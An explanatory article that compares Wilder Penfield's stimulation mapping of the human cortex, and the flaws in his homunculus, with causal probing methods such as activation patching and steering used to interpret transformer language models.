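# Penfield's Brain Stimulation Mapping as a Model for Causal Probing of Neural Networks

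## What do brain stimulation mapping and causal probing of neural networks have in common?

In stimulation mapping, a surgeon passes a weak electric current into points on the exposed brain of an awake patient and records the movement, sensation or interruption that follows. Wilder Penfield (1891–1976), an American neurosurgeon at McGill University in Montreal, made it a standard part of operations for epilepsy. Between the 1930s and the 1950s he also used it to chart the regions that control movement and receive sensation.

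Causal probing is a family of methods in which researchers change some of the numbers inside an artificial neural network while it processes an input, then measure the effect on the output. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

Both methods investigate what a part does by disturbing it and observing how the rest of the system responds. Penfield also asked his patients what they felt. Since 2025, AI researchers have done something similar by altering a language model's internal state and asking the model to report any change it detects.

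### Why surgeons operate on awake patients

The cortex is the outermost layer of the brain, and perception, movement, speech and reasoning all depend on it. In some people with epilepsy, drugs fail to control the seizures, but a surgeon can remove the area where they start if it is small enough. Scientific American's *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience* explains that removing too little may not stop the seizures, while removing too much may leave the patient unable to speak, see or walk. The folds of the cortex differ from person to person, so the surgeon has to test where a patient's speech area ends rather than rely on a standard atlas.

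Penfield learned stimulation mapping from Otfried Foerster, who operated under local anaesthesia and used electric current to find the motor and sensory areas before he cut out scarred tissue. Penfield and his partner William Cone performed their first operation of this kind in North America in November 1928, according to the history *Psychomotor seizures, Penfield, Gibbs, Bailey and the development of anterior temporal lobectomy*. The patient, a young man with as many as 20 seizures a day, improved after three operations.

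Surgeons can map movement in a sleeping patient because they can see a finger twitch. Aaronson, Martinez Del Campo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation*, generally prefer to do so when movement is the only concern, and lean towards waking the patient when they need to test speech or complex tasks. Mapping sensation requires an awake patient, since only the patient can tell the surgeon that a hand tingles. Krug, Salzman and Waddell (2015), in *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*, argue more generally that to investigate how brain activity generates perception, experimenters must intervene directly in subjects who can report the effect. Penfield could ask his patients what they felt, whereas earlier physiologists such as David Ferrier and Charles Sherrington had stimulated the cortex of monkeys and could only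 guess whether the animals felt anything.

### Why recording activity is not enough

A recording of brain activity shows which regions are active while a person does something, but not which of them the person needs in order to do it. A region that becomes active whenever someone speaks may be driving the speech or responding to the sound of the voice. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of deception. Neuroscientists have found parts of the prefrontal cortex that become active when people deceive, but still debate whether deception depends on them.

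Neuroscientists call this weakness of brain imaging the "causality gap", a term that *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* uses in arguing for renewed study of brain damage. An intervention helps close the gap because the experimenter decides when the change happens. If speech stops every time the current is turned on and resumes when it is turned off, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

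### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at a given layer and position are called activations.

In a standard transformer, each layer has two modules. The attention module brings in information from other positions in the text. The second module, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector that reaches it. Each adds its result to that vector, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field. If h is the vector on arrival at a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step:

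h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector h″ goes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the modules have added so far. This makes the transformer convenient for experiments, because changing the sum at one layer changes the input to every later layer.

The researcher can also inspect every activation, which no surgeon can do with nerve cells, but inspection alone does not show which activations cause the network's behaviour. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to models that encode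 linguistic properties their task does not require. They cite a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

Like Penfield, interpretability researchers intervene on the system they study. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) demonstrate this on a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, images of a sound's frequencies over time. They ran the model on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and saved the output of the MLP in each layer. Then they ran it on the sound of rain, replacing the MLP output in one layer at a time with the saved output from that layer. Replacing it in the first layer raised the model's score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed its answer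 from rain to vacuum cleaner. Replacing it in the second or third layer also changed the answer.

The two main techniques for causal probing are activation patching and steering. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction.

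### Five parts of an experiment

Experiments on a cortex and on a transformer have five parts in common:

1. The site is the place where the experimenter intervenes.
2. The perturbation is what the experimenter does there.
3. The readout is whatever the experimenter measures afterwards, such as a movement, a spoken report or the probability of an output.
4. The control is a comparison case, with no perturbation or with a different one.
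5. The inference is the step from the observed effect to a claim about what the site does.

When a surgeon looks for the part of the cortex that moves the hand, the site is a point on the precentral gyrus, the fold that holds the primary motor cortex. The perturbation is a train of current pulses. Aaronson and colleagues report that Penfield's original pattern, 50 to 60 cycles per second for one to four seconds, is still the standard. The readout is a finger twitch, which the surgeon sees or detects by recording from the muscles.

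As a control, the surgeon can test neighbouring points or run a sham trial, holding the electrode in place with the current off. Stimulation can also set off a burst of abnormal discharges that outlasts the current and may itself cause a movement. *Surgical Treatment of Brain Tumor-Related Epilepsy*, a recent clinical review, therefore advises surgeons to record the cortex's electrical activity while they map. If these checks reveal no other explanation for the twitch, the surgeon infers that the point belongs to a pathway controlling the hand and tries to leave it intact.

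*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make neural networks talk like people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The site was the residual stream after a chosen layer. To build the perturbation, the researchers took transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting and has little grammar, and had the model read them as if they were its own answers. They averaged the activations and subtracted the average for control transcripts, which gave a vector representing whatever separates the two groups. They multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it at every position while the model read a prompt and wrote its answer. For the readout, two experts sorted the steered answers into five classes.

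The experiment's control, in the sense of the list above, is the answer the same model gives to the same prompt with nothing added, not the control transcripts, which helped make the vector. A stricter control would add a random vector of the same length, since adding any large enough vector might garble the model's language. If the experts label the steered answer as Broca's aphasia and the control answers as something else, the researchers can infer that this direction in the activations influences the features of speech that mark the condition.

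They may not be able to infer much more. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar case, a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. They warn that successful steering with this direction does not show that it is the only or complete way the model represents refusal. Surgeons face a comparable difficulty but can usually tolerate it, because they only need to decide where not to cut. Aaronson and colleagues concede that how stimulation produces its effects is generally poorly understood, and that current applied within the motor cortex may cause a contraction, block a movement or have no visible effect.

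### Published comparisons with neuroscience

Several groups have argued that interpretability should learn from neuroscience. He et al. organise their case around the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level describes what a system does, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds numbers, which is the computational level. At the algorithmic level, it may work on decimal numerals, adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it may use gears or silicon.

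He and colleagues place lesions, temporary silencing and activation patching together at the implementation level. They think much interpretability research has stayed at that level, and they want researchers to characterise a behaviour carefully before searching for the components that produce it. They also borrow the double dissociation from neuropsychology as a rule of evidence. If damage to region A impairs one ability but spares another, and damage to region B does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on separate mechanisms. A single dissociation is weaker evidence of this. They caution that a successful patch shows that changing a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour could arise without that component.

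In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also use Marr's levels, and they treat activation patching as the analogue of optogenetics, a technique that controls genetically selected neurons with light. Comparing patching to optogenetics suggests more precision than comparing it to Penfield's method would. Optogenetics can target one type of cell among its neighbours, while electrical stimulation like Penfield's is much cruder. The electrodes used on patients today deliver enough current to affect a million or more nerve cells, by Scientific American's estimate.

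Hu and colleagues are concerned with what an intervention proves. They propose five principles, under the general warning that every result depends on how the researcher measured it. Researchers should:

- treat their chosen unit of explanation, whether a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis;
- separate information that is present from information that the system uses;
- separate causal relevance from causal role;
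- work out how the parts with known roles depend on one another;
- look for what stays constant across conditions, and revise the original unit if necessary.

The third principle, which distinguishes causal relevance from causal role, bears most directly on stimulation. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with zebra finches. A bird's singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so the immediate breakdown was a poor guide to what the region itself contributed. Transformers behave similarly. After an experimenter disables an attention head, one of the parallel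 units of an attention module, later components partly compensate, which is called self-repair.

The same doubt applies to the twitching hand. The stimulated point might originate commands to the fingers or relay commands from elsewhere, and the hand would twitch in either case. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation they suspect and derive predictions that would distinguish it from other explanations. These predictions should cover where and when the effect appears, what else changes, and what stays the same.

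Some experiments already combine the two fields. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) describes a language model that takes recorded brain activity as input and answers questions about it. When the researchers boosted the part of the recording that corresponds to seeing people, a procedure they call "in-silico microstimulation", the model mentioned people more often in captions for scenes that contained none. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a network to choose stimulation sites in the visual cortex of two macaques. Stimulation changed the animals' choices in a recognition task, and the network's predictions for each site correlated strongly with their behaviour. This is good evidence that perturbing a network can predict the effect of perturbing a brain. However, this network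 was designed to imitate the spatial layout of the cortex, which ordinary language models lack.

He, Ku, Hu and their colleagues discuss lesions, silencing and stimulation in general. Penfield's patients, unlike a songbird in a silencing experiment, could describe what the current did. His operations are therefore a closer match for recent experiments in which researchers steer a language model and ask it what it notices. They are also a harder test of the analogy, because the readout is the subject's own account. Which of the five parts carry over from Penfield's operations to transformers?

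## How did Penfield turn responses into a map?

During each operation, Penfield recorded what happened when he stimulated particular points on the patient's brain. Edwin Boldrey, one of his trainees, later transferred the points from more than a hundred patients onto shared charts. In 1937 the two men published the charts with a drawing that became far more famous. It shows a human figure stretched out along the cortex, with a small trunk, large hands and an enormous tongue. Neurologists call it the homunculus, Latin for "little man".

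Others had stimulated the human brain before Penfield. Aaronson and colleagues trace the practice to Robert Bartholow, who made a patient's muscles contract in 1874 by putting electrodes into exposed brain tissue. In a 1909 sketch that they reprint, the surgeon Harvey Cushing marked the movements and sensations of an awake patient. Nineteenth-century experimenters had crude instruments and judged the strength of a current by how it felt on their own tongues. Penfield had better equipment, many more patients and a routine for keeping records.

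### The operation

Penfield numbed the scalp with a local anaesthetic, opened the skull and folded back the membranes over the brain. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, so the patient could stay awake while Penfield touched the cortex. Macmillan's *Mapping Cortical Functions* shows one operation in which the patient lies on his right side with the left half of his brain exposed. An anaesthetist watches his responses, and a neurologist monitors the electrical activity of the cortex.

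Penfield began with a weak current and raised it in small steps until it produced a response. The lowest strength that produces a response is called the threshold. By staying close to it, he limited the spread of the current and reduced the risk of a seizure. He then stimulated the rest of the exposed cortex point by point.

When a point responded, Penfield laid a small numbered ticket on it and dictated what he had seen and what the patient had said. He stimulated some points again to check that the response recurred. Before he removed any tissue, his team photographed the cortex with the tickets in place, and he sketched the folds and the numbered points. Anyone who read the notes could match each response to a place in the photograph. According to the encyclopedia entry *Penfield, Wilder Graves*, the tickets went on points where stimulation had produced an interesting result, so a point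 where nothing happened might be unmarked in the photograph.

The records grew more exact over time. Baldwin's thesis on Penfield's cases, *Functional Representation in the Temporal Lobe of Man* (1952), reports that staff wrote down the patients' answers word for word and in order. The surgeon also measured each point's position in centimetres so that he could transfer it to a standard chart of the brain. The code "L 4-2", for example, meant a point on the outer surface of the temporal lobe, 4 cm back from its tip and 2 cm below the groove that forms its upper edge.

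Penfield was also looking for the source of the seizures. Many seizures that start in one part of the brain begin with an aura, a feeling or twitch that the patient learns to recognise. If stimulating a point reproduced the aura, that point probably lay in or near the tissue he wanted to remove.

### Movements, sensations and interruptions

The 1937 paper includes a list of responses from a single patient, which Costandi, in *Rethinking the homunculus*, reproduces. The points lie on the precentral gyrus and on the postcentral gyrus, the fold behind it. A deep groove called the central sulcus separates the two. This is a selection from the list:

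| Ticket | Gyrus | What the patient reported | What the surgeon observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Postcentral | Tingling from the knee to the right foot | Nothing noted |
| 8 | Postcentral | The thumb seemed to move | No visible movement |
| G | Precentral | Nothing noted | The knee bent |
| 18 | Precentral | A wish to move the arm and hand | Both twitched slightly |
| B | Precentral | He could not help closing his right eye | He closed both eyes |
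| C | Precentral | He could not help making a noise | He made a small sound and his lips moved |

Penfield could see the movements, but he could learn about the sensations only from the patients' reports. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* notes that the movements often surprised the patients because they had not intended to move. At tickets 8 and B, the patient's report disagreed with what Penfield observed.

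Interruption is harder to detect, because the patient has to be doing something that the current can interrupt. If a patient is silent, stimulating a point essential for speech may appear to do nothing. Aaronson and colleagues make the same distinction for movement, calling a contraction in a resting muscle a "positive" response and the arrest of a movement the patient is trying to make a "negative" response.

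Penfield took some years to find a good test for speech, as Leblanc (2024) recounts in *The Pavlovian interpretation of speech and aphasia*. In 1935, Penfield discovered that stimulating the lower part of the precentral gyrus on either side of the brain could make a patient utter a sustained vowel. This located control of the voice but not of language. He then tried to block speech by injecting local anaesthetic into the cortex and by pressing on it with his thumb. Both methods failed, and the injections left small cysts.

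By 1946 Penfield was stimulating the cortex while patients named small objects or pictures, and sometimes while they read or counted. A patient who could not name an object had to explain or mime what it was for. This helped distinguish patients who had lost the word from those who no longer recognised the object.

Lamar Roberts, one of Penfield's research fellows, sorted the results into two groups. In the non-aphasic group, the current disturbed the production of speech, and the patient stopped, hesitated or slurred. Stimulating either side of the brain produced these responses. In the aphasic group, the current disturbed language itself. The patient could still talk but could not name the object, gave it the wrong name or muddled the numbers while counting. These responses came only from the left side.

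Even with a good test, the speech map showed only where stimulation interrupted speech, not how much harm removing that tissue would do. Stimulation interrupted speech in both the rear language area, around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, and the supplementary motor area, mostly on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Patients were mute after surgeons removed tissue from the supplementary motor area but recovered completely within about ten days, whereas removing tissue from the rear language area caused permanent aphasia.

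### From 126 patients to one drawing

The homunculus predates most of the work on speech and covers only movement and bodily sensation. Boldrey made the first analysis in his master's thesis at McGill, *The architectonic subdivision of the mammalian cerebral cortex* (1936), which included results from 105 patients. Neuroscience News' *Researchers discover the origin and evolution of a famous concept* describes his method. He plotted each stimulation point on one of 28 charts, each for a single function such as swallowing or finger movement. He positioned the point by its distance from the central sulcus and the Sylvian fissure (the groove above the temporal lobe), two landmarks that every brain has. Each chart became a cluster of dots from many patients, with some dots far from the rest.

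Penfield and Boldrey's paper appeared in the journal *Brain* in December 1937 and covered 126 patients whom Penfield had operated on between 1928 and 1936. *A little man of some importance* (Catani, 2017) gives the most detailed modern account of how they reached the homunculus. Boldrey sketched 170 summary maps from Penfield's notes, photographs and drawings. Penfield and Boldrey left out responses they thought unreliable, for example because of epileptic activity, because a tumour had shifted the cortex or because they could not reproduce the response. They judged by eye which responses to leave out and how to fit each brain to the common template.

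To draw a body from such maps, Penfield and Boldrey sized each part by the length of its territory along the central sulcus, rather than by the number of points for that part or the area that enclosed them. Textbooks later reprinted the drawing without this detail, and readers assumed that the proportions represented area.

Hortense Cantlie, a medical illustrator at McGill, drew the figure as an acrobat hanging upside down from a trapeze. It appears after 42 pages and 27 other figures, with only a few lines of text to introduce it.

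### What Catani found in the original data

Before Penfield, researchers disagreed about whether movement and sensation shared one region of the cortex or occupied separate ones. Experiments on apes had persuaded many that the central sulcus was the border, with movement in front and sensation behind. Penfield and Boldrey's results did not fit this division neatly. They reported many movements from stimulation behind the sulcus and many sensations from stimulation in front of it.

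Mark Preul and colleagues later measured the areas on Penfield's published maps, in a study that Neuroscience News summarises. On average, 29% of the sensory area lay in front of the sulcus and 31% of the motor area lay behind it. They concluded that a homunculus drawn strictly from the evidence would not have looked human.

Catani laid the sensory maps for different body parts on top of one another. Near the central sulcus they overlapped heavily, with four or more body parts sharing some places. Some combinations were unsurprising, such as the arm and hand, but others included the mouth along with the arm and hand. A drawing of a single body cannot show this overlap, because each part can appear in only one place.

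Some of the overlap could come from the pooling itself. Suppose one patient's hand area lies 4 to 6 cm from the top of the central sulcus and the face area 6 to 8 cm. In a second patient, both areas lie 1 cm lower, so the hand area is at 5 to 7 cm and the face area at 7 to 9 cm. The areas don't overlap in either patient. But on a pooled map, the hand area runs from 4 to 7 cm and the face area from 6 to 9 cm, so they overlap by 1 cm. The pooled hand area is also 3 cm long, although each patient's is only 2 cm.

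Pooling probably isn't the whole explanation, because surgeons often find that a single point in one patient affects more than one body part. Penfield and Boldrey saw something similar within the hand, where the most common finger response was a movement of all the fingers together, or of two that normally work together, such as the thumb and index finger.

Catani also found errors in the counting. The text of the 1937 paper gives 21 points for movement of the mouth and lips, one of its figures shows 64, and another shows more than 100. The maps also take no account of how strong the current was, how many patients contributed to an area or how many times each patient was stimulated. One outlying point could therefore enlarge a body part's territory as much as a dozen consistent ones.

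The strength of the current can even change the kind of response. Aaronson and colleagues cite a study in which a weak current stopped a movement and a stronger current at the same place produced one. If a map pooled the two strengths, readers would see both effects but couldn't tell why they differ.

The map also depended on who the patients were. Costandi reports that only nine of the patients whose responses informed the homunculus were confirmed to be women, and only one of them described any genital sensation. Penfield assumed that the female genitals were represented next to the foot, as he believed the male genitals were. In 2022, Andrea Knop and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 women during clitoral stimulation and found the response near the area for the hips and upper legs.

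Catani redrew the homunculus from the published data three times, using area, then length, then number of points. The original figure did not match any of these versions. Its tongue was too large, a mistake Penfield corrected in a new version in 1950. When Catani used area, the arm became much bigger, close in size to the hand and fingers.

### Penfield's warning and Walshe's attack

Penfield seems to have taken the drawing less literally than many of his readers did. When he published the 1950 version with Theodore Rasmussen, he warned that such drawings "may easily become confusing" if people attached too much significance to their shape and proportions. He also called the homunculus an aid to memory and a cartoon in which scientific accuracy was impossible.

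Some of his colleagues thought it did harm anyway. At a symposium in London, with Penfield in the audience, the neurologist Francis Walshe mocked the homunculi as descendants of Lewis Carroll's Jabberwock. He said they were meant to depict nature but showed "something quite unnatural". By then, Penfield and his colleagues had drawn more homunculi, including one for the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Snyder and Whitaker, in *Neurologic Heuristics and Artistic Whimsy*, ask whether the appeal of the pictures began to guide the science, instead of the science guiding the pictures.

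Walshe had a point, although the 1937 paper was more careful than its most famous figure. The paper describes the overlap across the central sulcus and includes the maps for the separate body parts, which is why Catani could reanalyse them 80 years later. A student who saw only the homunculus in a textbook could not have learned about the overlap or the separate maps.

### Sites where nothing happened

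The maps of 1937 have another weakness, which no redrawing can repair. They show where stimulation produced a response but not how often it failed to. To estimate how likely a place is to produce a given response, a researcher needs both numbers:

probability of a response = stimulations that produced it ÷ all stimulations at that place

Ten dots in one place on a map could mean ten responses in 12 attempts (83%) or ten in 100 (10%), and the map would look the same. Surgeons also expose and test some parts of the cortex more often than others, so a dense cluster of dots may partly reflect how often they tested there.

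Stimulation often fails to produce a movement or sensation. In a 1992 review of the records of 35 patients with seizures who had grids of electrodes implanted on the surface of the brain, only 346 of 1,381 stimulations (25.1%) produced a movement, the arrest of a movement or a sensation on the opposite side of the body. The grids also covered areas that have little to do with movement or touch, so the figure would probably be higher for the motor and sensory strips alone.

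In the same records, the motor responses were widely scattered. About a third came from behind the central sulcus or from more than 10 mm in front of it, outside the narrow strip where textbooks place the motor cortex. In patients with brain lesions, fewer than a third of the responses came from inside the strip. Most of Penfield's patients had diseased or scarred brains, so lesions may have distorted his maps too.

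More recent studies have tried to avoid these problems. Roux, Niare and colleagues (2020), in *Functional architecture of the motor homunculus detected by electrostimulation*, stimulated 100 patients who had no motor deficit and no lesion in the precentral gyrus, and recorded the positions in standard brain coordinates. *A probabilistic functional atlas based on extraoperative electrocortical stimulation mapping* covers 2,124 trials in 125 patients with epilepsy, including trials in which nothing happened. In the resulting map, probabilities change gradually and differ greatly between patients. Stimulation well behind the usual motor area, in the parietal association cortex, also produced some movements.

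Interpretability researchers can make similar mistakes when they average activation patching results. Suppose patching one layer changes the output by 1.0 on a tenth of the prompts and has no effect on the rest, while patching another layer changes it by 0.1 on every prompt. Both layers have a mean effect of 0.1, so they look equally important, although the first may do something specific and the second may have only a weak general influence. Readers need the results for individual prompts, including those where patching did nothing, to tell the two layers apart.

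### The regions between the foot, hand and mouth

*A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues, 2023) is the strongest recent challenge to the homunculus. Gordon and colleagues scanned seven adults for hours each using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The long scans let them map each brain separately, whereas most such studies scan many people briefly and average the results. They then looked for the patterns they found in datasets covering about 50,000 people.

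Gordon and colleagues found the expected areas for the foot, hand and mouth, but these did not form a continuous strip. Three other regions lay between them, with strong connections to one another and to a network that helps plan and control actions. In a task where participants prepared a movement and then carried it out, these three regions were more active during preparation, while the foot, hand and mouth areas were not. Gordon and colleagues named the system the somato-cognitive action network, or SCAN, and proposed that it coordinates the body as a whole.

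They also proposed a different layout for the areas Penfield had identified. In the arm and hand area, for example, the fingers are at the centre, with the wrist, elbow and shoulder in rings around them. A surgeon stimulating points down the precentral gyrus would therefore reach the shoulder area twice, once above the hand area and once below it. This could explain why surgeons sometimes find the same body part represented at two separate places, with another in between.

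Penfield could easily have missed the in-between regions. Gordon and colleagues estimate that he obtained movements from about half of the sites he stimulated in the motor cortex. They add that surgeons historically did not document stimulations that failed to produce movement, so the estimate must be rough. When they reanalysed a recent stimulation study, they found a zone that had never produced movement in any patient, and it matched the middle of the three regions. They suspect that safe currents are too weak to produce movement there. The lack of movement would also be expected if the region planned actions without directly driving the muscles, and the stimulation data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

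Later work supports parts of the proposal. Sadiq and Waugh (2026), in *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, found that the in-between regions responded 3.4 times more strongly to the cue for a movement than during the movement. *A generalized epilepsy network derived from brain abnormalities and deep brain stimulation* links the same regions to a form of epilepsy that affects both sides of the brain. The epilepsy network aligned more closely with these regions than with the leg, hand and mouth areas.

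It now seems well supported that the regions exist, but the account of what they do is less secure because it depends heavily on recordings of activity rather than on interventions. Gordon and colleagues also published a diagram to replace the homunculus and, like Penfield, warned readers not to treat it as a precise map.

### What surgeons still use

The broad order of the homunculus has held up. The legs are usually represented near the top of the motor cortex, the arm and hand lower down, and the face, mouth and tongue lower still. Researchers had found this order in apes and in people before 1937. Penfield was also right that the hands and mouth take up far more cortex than their size would suggest. Catani relates this to the number of nerve connections each body part has, which is greatest for parts that make fine movements or fine distinctions of touch.

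The order is less reliable in detail. Costandi writes that the sequence of responses from top to bottom was the same in every patient, but Catani says that surgeons have rarely found such an orderly pattern in individuals. In the patient from the 1937 list, the point on the precentral gyrus that made his arm and hand twitch lay above the one that made him shrug, although the homunculus places the shoulder above the hand.

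Surgeons can work with a simplified map because they use the homunculus only to decide where to start looking. David Steven, a neurosurgeon at Western University in Ontario, told Costandi that it may be oversimplified but remains essential for planning and carrying out operations. Surgeons then test the patient during the operation. The violinist Dagmar Turner, for example, played her instrument while surgeons removed her brain tumour so that they could avoid damaging her motor cortex.

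*From non-human to human primates* (Gambaretti, Viganò and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method has changed. Surgeons still use Penfield's long trains of pulses, usually at 2 to 7 milliamperes in awake patients and 7 to 16 in sleeping ones. Many also use a newer technique that delivers about five short pulses at a much higher frequency, 250 to 500 cycles per second, while electrodes record the muscles' response. By combining the two techniques and distinguishing between the different nerve fibres leaving the motor cortex, surgeons can now remove some tumours from the primary motor cortex that they once considered inoperable.

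## What in a neural network corresponds to Penfield's electrode?

Penfield's electrode delivered a current that the brain had not produced, at a place and strength he chose. Of the two main techniques for probing neural networks, steering is a closer match than activation patching because it also adds a foreign signal at an adjustable strength. With patching, the experimenter can insert a state that the network itself produced on another run, which Penfield could not do with a brain.

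### How activation patching works

Researchers begin with two prompts that are alike except in one respect and that lead the model to different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome". They call the first the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt. The experiment takes three runs:

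1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component with the saved one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

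The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest, such as each attention head, and compares the effects.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. A common readout is the logit difference, which here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". To compare results across prompts, researchers normalise the effect:

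effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

effect = (2 − (−1)) ÷ (3 − (−1)) = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

The patch restores three quarters of the difference between the two runs. In terms of probability, "Paris" is about 20 times as likely as "Rome" in the clean run and about 7 times as likely in the patched run. In the corrupted run, "Rome" is nearly 3 times as likely as "Paris".

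An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result, but the effect can fall outside this range. If the patched run had given −2, the effect would be −0.25, because the patch moved the model further from "Paris". The ratio is also unstable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the denominator is close to zero. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses the same formula but counts values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. This stops a few extreme values from dominating an average, but it hides components that move the model away from the right answer.

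The choice of prompts determines what a patch can reveal. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) start from a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt locates those that represent its language. Neither experiment would find a component that responds the same way to both of its prompts, however important that component is to the answer.

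### Restoring and corrupting

The Eiffel Tower experiment copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, which is restoring. Researchers can also do the reverse and copy a corrupted activation into a clean run, which is corrupting. (Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising.) If restoring an activation brings the right answer back, that activation was sufficient to do so. If corrupting it destroys the right answer, the activation was necessary. For corrupting, the useful number is the share of the difference that the patch destroys:

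share lost = (clean − patched) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

The two experiments can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Corrupting either the head or the neuron stops the model from producing "Prize", so only the corrupting experiment finds both.

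Suppose two attention heads can each supply the answer without the other. Restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting either one alone has no effect, because the other still supplies it. A researcher who only corrupted components, one at a time, would conclude that neither head matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that interpretability research will systematically miss such causes, because it usually treats something as a cause only if removing it changes the result.

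The measured effect of restoring a component late in the network also includes the effects of earlier components, because the saved activation comes from a run in which every earlier component had clean input. This is why restoring the neuron in the "Nobel" example could bring back the answer without any contribution from the head.

Penfield's tests resemble these two experiments. When stimulation moved a resting hand, he learned that activating that point was sufficient for a movement. When it stopped a patient from naming a picture, he had some evidence that the tissue was necessary for naming. But he used the same current in both cases and could not choose whether it would excite a point or disrupt it. He had to infer which had happened from the response.

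### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to find a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and is tiny by current standards. A typical prompt in their task begins with Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

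Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the final scores directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. An ordinary patch changes the input to everything downstream, so they developed path patching, which sends the replaced activation only along chosen connections. They ended up with 26 heads. The main groups carry out three steps:

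1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) use this signal to turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other heads with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone still achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. They also predicted that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" did not have this effect. This result supports the proposed roles more strongly than another patch would have, because it involves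 no intervention inside the network.

Two of their checks went less well. When they disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over, an example of self-repair. When they searched for combinations of heads whose removal would expose a gap between the circuit and the full model, they found gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference, which showed that the circuit was incomplete.

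Later work showed that the circuit Wang and colleagues found accounts for much of the model's success but few of its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the rest, the circuit gave the right name. They then made 63 additions to the circuit, each allowing another head to operate at a particular position. On a separate test set, this raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% and barely affected the correct answers.

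In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) question whether there is a single circuit to find. They trained a search procedure to find a subnetwork that performs the task, and then a second one that avoids the first one's connections. Both were 100% accurate, though they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections they used between them (4.1%). Each also appeared necessary, because removing either one from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance. This happened even though more than 90% of the other subnetwork remained in the model.

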